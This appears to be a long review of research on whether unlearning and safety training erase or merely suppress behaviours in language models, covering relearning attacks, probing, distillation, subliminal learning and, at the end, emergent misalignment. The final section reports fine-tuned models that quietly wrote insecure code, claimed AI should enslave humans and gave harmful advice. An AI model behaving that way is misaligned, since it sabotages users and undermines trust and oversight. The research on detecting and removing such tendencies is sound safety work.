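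A model can also lose the ability to produce something while still understanding it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows this with French. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. When the researchers switched off a single French feature in the language model Gemma 3, the model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its score on a test of general reasoning stayed about the same.

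Switching off a feature while the model runs doesn't change any weights, so the model's knowledge of French was bound to survive somewhere. The experiment shows how little it takes to stop the model from writing French. A tester who only asked it to write French would conclude that it didn't know the language. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may be similarly shallow, but leaves the question open.

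Another ICML 2026 paper, *Suppression is not Deletion*, does study training. Programming libraries regularly retire old functions, and a model that memorised the old ones will keep recommending them. The researchers applied four unlearning methods to code models with about seven billion weights. After each method, simple probes could still distinguish deprecated from current usage as well as in the untreated model, and a small amount of further fine-tuning brought the old recommendations back. They returned across two model families and two libraries.

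*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) reports a similar result for whole skills. Zhang made models forget a task by training them on random answers. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models failed on new examples too. On others, such as science questions, they forgot only the training examples and still answered very similar questions correctly. Even when the forgetting spread to new examples, a probe trained on the model's internal activity could still do the task reliably.

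### Toxicity after preference training

Most of this work is about knowledge and skills. Toxic language is closer to a tendency, because a model may produce it more or less often. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained it out of GPT-2 medium, a small and already old language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

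Before the training, the researchers built a probe that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then searched the MLPs for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe, and found several that push the model towards insults and swear words.

DPO cut the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activity arriving at the toxic units, so those units fired less. Lee and colleagues then made the weights that switch on seven of those units ten times larger. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model was no worse at predicting ordinary text.

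The small change in the weights is weak evidence by itself that the toxicity was suppressed rather than removed, since that change was enough to halve it. The intervention is much better evidence, because the toxic vectors still worked as soon as something switched them on.

Later work revised the explanation of how DPO switches off toxic units. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic units to their post-DPO activity levels. If Lee and colleagues' account were complete, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO does. It produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

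The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP units. Slightly more than half of the units came to contribute less to toxicity and the others more, leaving a net reduction. Part of that reduction came from increased activity in units that push away from toxic language. Copying the shifts in all four groups of units that reduce toxicity reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

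Multiplying the input weights of seven toxic units by ten restores all the toxicity, even though silencing the toxic units explains little of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This is probably because such a large change can outweigh many small shifts elsewhere. Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic vectors remain usable, and the later study showed that DPO doesn't work mainly by turning them off. In terms of gates and circuits, the gate is spread over the whole network. The circuit is still there on either account, since the later study also found that the value vectors hardly changed.

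*MetaSteer* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, treating DPO as adding roughly the same direction to the model's internal activity for every input. The model's preference between two next words depends linearly on its final internal state, so adding a direction there shifts the preference by a fixed amount. If the approximation is good, subtracting the direction should restore much of the old behaviour.

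Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting made the changes so small and so widely spread. Developers include this penalty to preserve the model's other abilities. The toxic vectors may therefore have survived because of the penalty, and gradient descent without it might change them more.

### Is the network still using what a probe finds?

The probes may have found information the network doesn't use, an objection already raised about sycophancy. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this as the main concern about probing. In the code models, for instance, old and new functions usually have different names. If the probe reads the model's activity on text that contains those names, it might separate them without using anything the model once knew about the library.

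A powerful enough probe can even learn a task by itself. The standard check is a control task with meaningless labels. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) tested a part-of-speech probe by also giving each word one of 17 labels at random, the same number as the real categories. A probe can get these right only by memorising them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines selectivity as the probe's performance on the real task minus its performance on the control task. If a probe got 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, the 95% would be weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

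Selectivity doesn't settle whether the network uses the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes were highly accurate on properties that the model didn't need for its task. To test for use, researchers have to change something inside the network and watch what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to do this, which removes the information and measures the effect on the network's behaviour. If h is the network's internal activity and w is the direction the probe reads, scaled to length 1, the simplest version replaces h with

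h − (w·h)w

Ablating the direction w removes the part of the activation vector h along w and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If behaviour doesn't change, the network wasn't relying on that direction.

Removing information can also damage a model in unrelated ways. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested for this by comparing targeted deletions with deletions of random directions. With an older removal method, the random deletions hurt the model more in two cases out of three, so a drop in performance was weak evidence that the targeted information mattered. The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, didn't have this problem.

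Amnesic probing, however, can't distinguish a suppressed tendency from a useless remnant like the broken human gene for making vitamin C. Neither affects the output on the tested inputs, so deleting the information behind either one changes nothing. The objection that the network no longer uses the information is therefore true in both cases. The difference is whether the information would still produce the behaviour if nothing blocked it.

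Activation patching can test whether the information a probe has identified is sufficient to produce the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts it with amnesic probing on this point. It would be sensible to use amnesic probing before the corrective training, to check that the probe has found part of the machinery behind the behaviour, and patching afterwards, to check whether that part still works. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the seven toxic units comes close to this. The code-model study has no such intervention, but it found that the old behaviour returned after a little fine-tuning. How strongly this suggests that the machinery survived depends on how quickly a control model would have learned the same behaviour.

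### When the control model fails the test

An experiment on image classifiers shows that patching needs a control model too. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of making a classifier forget a category, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond mainly to birds. Deleting those features from the original classifier cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other categories, so the classifier depended on them to recognise birds. They then pushed the same features towards their original values in each classifier made to forget birds, and checked whether it recognised birds again.

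Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods suppress information rather than delete it. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% in a classifier trained with random labels, and in another trained with a form of gradient ascent.

One of the 12 methods, though, was to go back to the network as it was before it learned the ten categories and retrain it without any birds. This retrained network should be the baseline for true removal, but its accuracy on birds also rose from 0% to between 96% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to robust features the network had already acquired in its earlier training on a much larger collection of images. This is plausible, but it means that the retrained network is a control only for the later training.

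Another possibility is that the intervention itself supplies the answer. The formula moves each feature from its unlearned value towards its original value by a multiple α of the difference. An α of 1 would restore the original value exactly, but the researchers used 10, which goes well past it. Whichever explanation is right, a high score on this test can't distinguish a treated classifier from one that never learned the category in the later training, because both score about the same.

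There are other reasons to be cautious about sparse autoencoders. Jang and colleagues mention evidence that these autoencoders can extract features even from networks with random weights. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that the autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activity perfectly, so editing the features can't change whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

A true control for a large language model is usually too expensive, since it requires repeating the pre-training without the material in question. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) instead asked models about authors who don't exist. They compared a model's internal activity on a question that names its subject with its activity on the same question without the name. The differences pointed in similar directions from one question to the next for Harry Potter, but their directions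 varied widely for the invented authors. This contrast held in all ten models they tried.

Part of it may arise because the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world. If the other questions concern several unrelated people, the differences would scatter more anyway. Peleg and colleagues did find that, in unlearned models, greater scatter was associated with less recovery of the knowledge through examples in the prompt. The correlation was moderate, about −0.5, and its direction changed with the method of attack.

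### Evidence of real erasure

Some methods seem to remove things from the weights. The clearest case among the image classifiers is EU-K, which resets whole layers. Its accuracy on the forgotten category stayed at 0% wherever Jang and colleagues restored the features, on both image sets they tried, while the retrained control's did not. EU-K's new layers may just be unable to use the old features, but that would still be a structural change. Like Kodama and colleagues' student, EU-K discards learned weights and starts again from new ones, so neither shows gradient descent dismantling an existing circuit.

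In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each unit in a language model raises or lowers the probability of a fact. They did this by multiplying the unit's activity by the gradient of that probability. After ordinary unlearning, the units that supported the fact had lost some of their influence, but opposing influence had grown by more, so training had mostly hidden the fact behind new inhibition.

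They then added a penalty that stops the opposing influence from growing. Training with this penalty reduced the supporting influence across all layers instead. Pope and Belrose expected gradient descent to do this, but here it required changing the training objective.

The penalty acts on the same quantity that the researchers used to detect hiding, so an independent check is important. They retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. This raised Llama 3.2's accuracy from 0% to 48.1% when the facts had been trained away with the ordinary version of the method, and to 14.8% when theEXTRA penalty had been used. In Qwen 2.5, the figures were 27.8% and 4.8%. Retraining Qwen on 30% of the facts raised accuracy to 29.4% even with the penalty, so the erasure was probably incomplete, although without a control model it's hard to say how much of that accuracy came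 from guessing. On Llama, an existing method without the penalty, called NPO, held accuracy to 18.3%, nearly as low as the 14.8% with the penalty.

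## What does fast relearning prove?

Kodama and colleagues' networks needed a median of 7 epochs to relearn a clause that gradient ascent had erased, and the code models went back to recommending retired functions after a little fine-tuning. These results may mean that the knowledge never left the weights. Psychologists have drawn similar conclusions about human memory since the 1880s, and they have a way to quantify them.

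### Savings

Suppose someone memorizes a poem and six months later can't recall a line of it. They would score zero on a recall test whether or not any trace of the poem remained. But if they relearn the poem faster than they first learned it, some trace probably remained. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, used this measure when he tested himself on lists of nonsense syllables. Roediger (1985) considers it perhaps the most ingenious part of Ebbinghaus's methods.

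The measure is called savings, which *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* defines as (L − Lₜ)/L, where L is the time the first learning took and Lₜ is the time relearning takes after a delay t. A list that took 20 minutes to learn and 10 minutes to relearn has savings of 0.5. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), reported savings of about 58% after 20 minutes and 21% after 31 days. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

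For a neural network, the useful comparison is with a control model:

savings = 1 − (training needed by the treated network ÷ training needed by a control model)

"Training needed" is the number of steps before the behaviour reaches a chosen level. Savings of 0 mean the treated network has no head start, and savings close to 1 mean it needs hardly any retraining.

Suppose a company has trained flattery out of a model. To see what is left, it fine-tunes the model on flattering replies until half of its answers flatter the user. This takes 40 steps, while a control model that never flattered anyone takes 400, so savings are 1 − 40/400 = 0.9. Reaching 90% of answers takes the treated model 300 steps and the control 600, so savings are only 0.5. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who reports savings should say how much of the behaviour had to come back.

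Ebbinghaus compared how quickly he relearned material with how quickly he had first learned it. The same comparison would be misleading for a language model, which may have picked up flattery gradually during pre-training, while it was still learning how sentences work. Any competent model would learn to flatter faster than that, even if it had never flattered before.

Both networks showed the fault equally weakly before the retraining. The lopsided gate-and-circuit network then relearned it in about 39 steps, while the balanced network, which had the same weights as a control, took 1,080. The savings are therefore about 0.96 for the lopsided network and 0 for the balanced one.

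### Relearning one thing and recovering another

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed that when they retrained a damaged network on some of the associations it had lost, it also got better at the others. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut studied the effect in a small network that had learned to pair 100 random rows of ten binary digits with 100 other random rows. Training it on five new pairs interfered with the old ones. They then retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, and in the early stages the other 50 improved almost as much. The pairs left out of retraining improved even when they retrained only ten.

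The pairs were random, so the network couldn't have worked out one from another. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pair is stored across many connections, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which helps the network recall the rest.

They analysed a simpler network with one output, in which random noise has damaged the weights. Suppose we retrain it very slightly on association A and see how much association B improves, as a fraction of the improvement from retraining on B itself. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions in which training would move the weights. If the inputs are long random rows of 0s and 1s, any two of them are about 60° apart, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. When the damage has made both outputs too high or both too low, retraining on A therefore helps B by 0.5. When the errors have opposite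 signs, it hurts B by 0.5. Two inputs 60° apart have errors of the same sign with probability 1 − 60/180 = 2/3, so the average transfer is

(2/3 × 0.5) − (1/3 × 0.5) = 1/6.

A sixth is not much, but the contributions of many retrained associations add up.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) proved a more general result for linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If random noise has damaged a network's n weights, relearning n₂ associations removes on average a fraction n₂/n of the error on the others, because the noise moves the weights in a random direction in n dimensions and relearning corrects the movement in n₂ of them. For example, relearning 90 out of 100 associations removes on average 90% of the error on the remaining ten if the network has 100 weights, but only 9% if it has 1,000.

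This kind of recovery doesn't depend on any similarity between the associations. Stone and Jupp joke that relearning to ride a unicycle could improve your French, if you had forgotten both and the same neurons stored them. They also proved that relearning old associations helps this recovery more than learning new ones of the same kind. Some studies have found the effect in people too. In one, participants learned a scrambled keyboard, forgot part of it, and recovered some letter positions by relearning others.

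But the effect depends on how the forgetting happened. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) considers a network that forgets because all of its weights shrink. If every weight halves, every output halves, and doubling the weights would restore all the associations perfectly. If the network instead relearns half of the associations, the weight changes that restore them are unrelated to the correct outputs for the other half, and on average make those outputs worse.

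So a network can retain everything it learned, in a form that a single multiplication would restore, and still not recover the rest of the material when someone retrains it on part. If the rest does come back, that is good evidence that it was still in the weights, but a failure to recover it doesn't show that it was removed.

### Facts that share nothing

A simple relearning test retrains a language model on the facts it was supposed to forget, which may just teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

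They define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model trained there and then made to forget the date. If unlearning removes the information completely, the two models' weights will differ only by chance, and nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, removal means

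I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They took sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn a whole set. Then they retrained it on 628 questions, four fifths of the set, and tested it on the other 157. If the retraining doesn't contain the answers, a model that gets them right must have had them in its weights.

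Researchers tested three unlearning methods. One combines gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on other text. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when the target topic comes up. The third trains the model on random wrong answers. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, it was above 88% with every method.

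This measure somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model gets 70% of four-option questions right and the unlearned one gets 62%, the recovery rate is about 89%. Guessing alone would get 25% right, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the rate to 37/45, or 82%. Either way, the conclusion is that most of the facts were still there.

Deeb and Roger also ran two checks that make their result much more convincing. In the first, they made up people with random birthdays, then took a model that had never seen these birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its best accuracy on the others was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so retraining on some birthdays doesn't reveal the rest. In the second, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The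 unlearned birthdays must still have been in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

Retraining often brought back forgotten facts even when Deeb and Roger did nothing to protect the model's other abilities. It also brought back many of the facts when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%. Protecting other abilities could still help preserve forgotten facts, much as the penalty for drifting may have protected the toxic vectors in GPT-2.

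The result was different for facts the researchers had added themselves. They taught the model random birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. When they used gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such set of facts, and RMU still left most of it recoverable. But researchers usually create model organisms by fine-tuning, so a method that removes a fault from a model organism might only suppress a fault acquired in pre-training.

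The test has other limits. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because restoring access to one fact would then leave the others hidden. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, and abilities don't divide into independent parts. For example, someone who relearns half of programming can work out much of the other half.

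Tendencies have the same problem. Suppose you retrained a model whose flattery had been trained out to flatter people about their politics, and it started praising their poems too. The old flattery might have come back, but a model that had never flattered anyone might also generalise from politics to poems. The only way to find out is to give such a model, as a control, the same retraining.

### Two students with the same outputs

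Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied toxicity in GPT-2, made one of the cleanest versions of this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English text. They call this second model an "oracle", and it serves as a control because it never learned Korean.

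Lee and colleagues then gave the bilingual model, the student, an unusually thorough form of corrective training. They trained it to reproduce the oracle's next-word probabilities on both English and Korean text. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next words, where p is the oracle's probability for a word and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. They trained a second student in the same way, starting from random weights.

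Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

They repeated the experiment with arithmetic. The original model could add, subtract, multiply and divide, while the oracle had been trained only on addition and subtraction. Again, the student with the old weights relearned multiplication and division much faster at every learning rate they tried.

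Comparing the two students' outputs on those texts could not have revealed the difference between them. The same was true of the lopsided and balanced two-weight networks, but Lee and colleagues found this in networks with millions of weights.

This also gives reason to doubt that gradient descent will dismantle a circuit once it has the right target. Developers never have a version of their model without the unwanted tendency to use as that target, and here even having one wasn't enough. Optimists can reasonably reply that Korean made up half of the model's training, so it may have been much more deeply embedded in the weights than a habit such as flattery would be. The models were also tiny by current standards, and longer training might have removed more of the Korean.

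### Unlearn, damage, distil

If the old weights are the problem, one solution is to start with new ones. Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. They then use distillation, training a student model from random weights to imitate the treated model, its teacher. Since the teacher no longer shows the ability, the student shouldn't acquire it. They tried this with three unlearning methods and found that the students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers did. Some were nearly as slow as models that had never seen the material.

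The result depends on how good the teacher is. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU left its model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. MaxEnt, which makes the model's answers on unwanted material as uncertain as possible, left 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model gave weaker protection. This makes sense, because a student trained to copy a teacher also copies any unwanted ability that still shows in the teacher's outputs.

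Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version in which they damage the weights instead of replacing them. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × (old weights) + α × β × (random noise)

where α sets how much damage to do and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. So most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and the noise adds little. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one until it recovers its useful abilities.

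More damage slowed relearning but made the model take more compute to repair. A small amount (α = 0.2) helped for Korean, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute. UNDO also needs far fewer labels, because the unlearning step used labels for only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it for the unwanted topic.

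Retraining a frontier model from scratch costs so much that a method 20–40% cheaper is still very expensive. But developers often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and for them, unlearning before distilling would add little to the cost.

UNDO did less well in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with two billion weights, and tested it on a benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and usefulness. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

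In this test, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so they multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. This destroys no information, since dividing by 0.75 would undo it exactly. If anything was erased, the repair training must have erased it by rebuilding the useful abilities in a different way. Stone and Jupp's shrunken network also seemed to have forgotten things that were easy to restore, which is a reason for some caution. Lee and colleagues did retrain directly on the unwanted material in seven different ways, which is a harder test than waiting for it to return by itself, but they didn't report trying to reverse the shrinking first.

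### Lists of numbers that make a model like cats

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can pass on traits that the teacher's outputs don't show. They told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

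Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Gemma-3-4B.

The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Let both start at θ₀, and suppose that training has moved the teacher a small distance d, to θ₀ + d. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small step of training to copy those outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

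dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step moves the student either towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers unrelated to the teacher's new trait. If the student starts somewhere else, the step may be unrelated to d. The calculation assumes that training changed the teacher, so it doesn't directly explain the cat experiment, in which the teacher's preference came from its instructions.

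The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small tables of numbers added to them. If this is right, ordinary fine-tuning may carry much less risk of passing on hidden traits. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it's hard to know whether LoRA also explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

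When using distillation to remove a fault, the safest choice is therefore a student with fresh random weights. A student that starts from the teacher's base model could pick up the teacher's hidden tendencies along with its good behaviour. The damaged networks in UNDO pose an intermediate risk because they keep part of the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues tested whether a lost ability came back, but they didn't test this for hidden preferences.

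### Never learning it in the first place

The oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiments had never seen any Korean, an advantage that no treatment can fully guarantee. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried the same approach with models of a more practical size, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that had been filtered to remove text about biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fine-tuning on the missing topic, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

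A model that never saw a topic provides a baseline for how fast the topic can be learned from scratch. If a treated model of the same size relearns it ten times faster, the treatment has left a great deal of what the model had learned in place.

Filtering training data is harder for a tendency such as flattery than for a technical subject. A developer can recognise most documents about a particular technical subject, but people flatter each other in letters, novels, reviews and job references. A filter that caught all of it would remove a large part of human writing. A model might also learn to flatter during later training, because the people who rate its answers enjoy it.

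*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to let a network learn something but control where it goes. Normally, each training example can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer attaches a mask to each example, usually made of 1s and 0s, and training multiplies the gradients by it. In the simplest case, the change to a weight is

−(learning rate) × (mask) × (gradient).

Where the mask is 0, the example has no effect on the weight. A developer could route all the Korean text to one small region of the network and everything else to the remaining weights, then delete that region after training. A more recent version, Selective Gradient Masking, also confines the topic to a dedicated set of weights.

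This method is close to what people imagine when they hope that training will cut a fault out of a network, except that the developer has arranged for the fault to be in one place. The developer has to decide what to remove before training starts, so the method can't help with a fault that nobody expected. It also depends on labels, because an unlabelled flattering passage would change the weights that are meant to stay.

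### Other reasons to learn quickly

Researchers can teach a large network almost anything, so a behaviour's return after retraining is not evidence that it was there before the retraining. Even Kodama and colleagues' student network, which had never seen the missing clause, learned it in a median of 17 epochs. Only the speed of relearning matters as evidence, and a network might learn quickly for several reasons other than surviving machinery.

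Related knowledge is probably the most common reason a model can relearn something quickly even after it was fully removed. A model trained on Spanish will learn Portuguese faster than one trained only on English, even if its training data contained no Portuguese. If the control model lacks the related knowledge, savings (how much faster the treated model learns than the control) will look high even if nothing remains of what training was meant to remove.

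This could affect even the Korean experiment. The bilingual model had trained on two billion tokens and the oracle on one billion, and the extra billion may have taught the bilingual model something general about handling two languages. To check, one could train another model on English and Finnish, make it copy the English-only oracle, and see how quickly it learned Korean. If it learned as fast as the model that used to know Korean, the head start would have little to do with Korean. The extra training seems unlikely to account for most of the difference, particularly since the arithmetic experiment had the same outcome, and the researchers replaced the missing multiplication and division in that experiment with extra English text.

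Savings also vary with the learning rate. Suppose that at a low rate the treated model takes 40 steps and the control takes 400, for savings of 0.9. At ten times that rate, the treated model might take 35 steps, because it is already overshooting, and the control 50, which reduces savings to 0.3. A fairer comparison uses the best rate for each model. Lee and colleagues tested several rates and reported the one that recovered the most at each stage, while Deeb and Roger tried six.

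The result also depends on the retraining data. Deeb and Roger recovered more hidden facts when they trained the model to predict the whole question and answer instead of only the letter of the right option. A researcher who had trained only on the letters would have underestimated how much information remained.

Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult, and these can make savings look too low. For example, a treated model might relearn flattery in 100 steps without an added obstacle, but need 400 with it. If the control also takes 400 steps, savings are zero, even though the mechanism behind the flattery is still in the model and available to anyone who gets around the obstacle. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. They had to try more learning rates and lengths of training than for the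 other methods, but they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### What a control model can't settle

Comparison with a good control model answers the objection that a network can be taught anything, because the control can be too. It also accounts for related knowledge if the two models have had the same training in everything else. A difference between them could still be due to chance. If three control models with different random starting weights take 300, 400 and 500 steps to learn the tendency, a treated model that takes 320 has savings of 0.2 compared with their average, even though one of the controls was faster.

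Even a large and reliable head start doesn't show what the treated model has kept. The imaginary model with the severed link needed fifty flattering examples where the control needed five thousand, so its savings are 0.99, yet it had no working circuit for flattery. A model with an intact circuit behind a closed gate might have the same savings. The first model would flatter only if further training restored the link, while the second might flatter as soon as an unusual input opened the gate. Savings measure how much less training the treated model needs than the control, so other evidence is needed to show whether the tendency could return without further training.

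The greatest practical difficulty is getting a control. If a large model acquired a fault in pre-training, making a control would mean repeating the pre-training without whatever caused the fault, which is often unknown. An easier control can mislead, as it did with Jang and colleagues' image classifiers, because the earlier network they used as a control had already learned useful features from other pictures.

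Model organisms are much easier to test, because researchers introduce the fault deliberately and can keep a copy of the model from before. They should give that copy the same corrective training as the faulty model, so that the two differ only in whether they ever had the fault, and then try to teach the fault to both. If the once-faulty model learns it no faster than the copy over a wide range of learning rates and examples, it's reasonable to say that the training removed the fault, at least from a model that acquired it by fine-tuning.

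## Does safety training remove a misaligned tendency or confine it to certain contexts?

Relearning experiments mostly involve facts and skills. Researchers who study misbehaviour more often correct a faulty model and then look for a situation in which it still misbehaves. Many of them study emergent misalignment, a fault that its discoverers did not expect.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security hole, with no warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also began to claim that AI should enslave humans, to praise Nazi ideology and to give harmful advice to people who had asked harmless questions.

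To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and had GPT-4o score how harmful each answer was. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. These models didn't show the same broad misbehaviour, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. The researchers suspect that the intention behind the code matters more. Quietly sabotaging a user fits a malicious assistant better than a helpful one, and a model that shifts towards the malicious one will answer other questions differently too. They also cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model. Training on insecure code strengthens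 this feature, and unrelated questions then activate it.

If one shared feature causes all this behaviour, the behaviour might be easy to correct. Betley and colleagues mention follow-up work in which fairly few good examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from an unrelated narrow task.

However, the misbehaviour was more common when a question resembled the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) cite a rise from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. A correction that worked on ordinary questions might therefore leave some misbehaviour on questions that resemble the original bad examples.

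### Correcting a misaligned model

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues first made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code. Then they fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 ordinary requests with helpful, honest and harmless replies. Finally, they asked it the same eight questions both alone and with a "coding prompt", an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

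After training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It also did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the coding prompt, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often as without it, but still only 0.41% of the time.

These rates are based on very few misaligned answers. Three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions make 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten of them. A tenfold difference implies about one misaligned answer to the plain questions, although the paper elsewhere gives the plain rate as 0.1%, which would make the difference only fourfold. If the true rates were equal, the misaligned answers would split at least as unevenly as ten to one by chance about 1% of the time, assuming the answers were independent. They may not have been, since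 the misaligned ones came mainly from two of the eight questions. But Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a second set of good examples, so the effect is probably real.

The effect of the correction depends on how often the uncorrected model gave misaligned answers, so the table uses both the 20% and 65% figures. The last row shows how much the correction reduced the odds of a misaligned answer (the number of misaligned answers for each acceptable one).

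| | Plain questions | With coding cues |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned before correction | 20% | 65% |
| Misaligned after correction | 0.04% to 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Odds divided by | 250 to 625 | about 450 |

On these figures, the correction worked about equally well with and without the coding cues. The model still misbehaves more in a coding context, but it did so before the correction too, so we don't need to assume that the correction taught it to suppress the misbehavior only when coding cues are absent.

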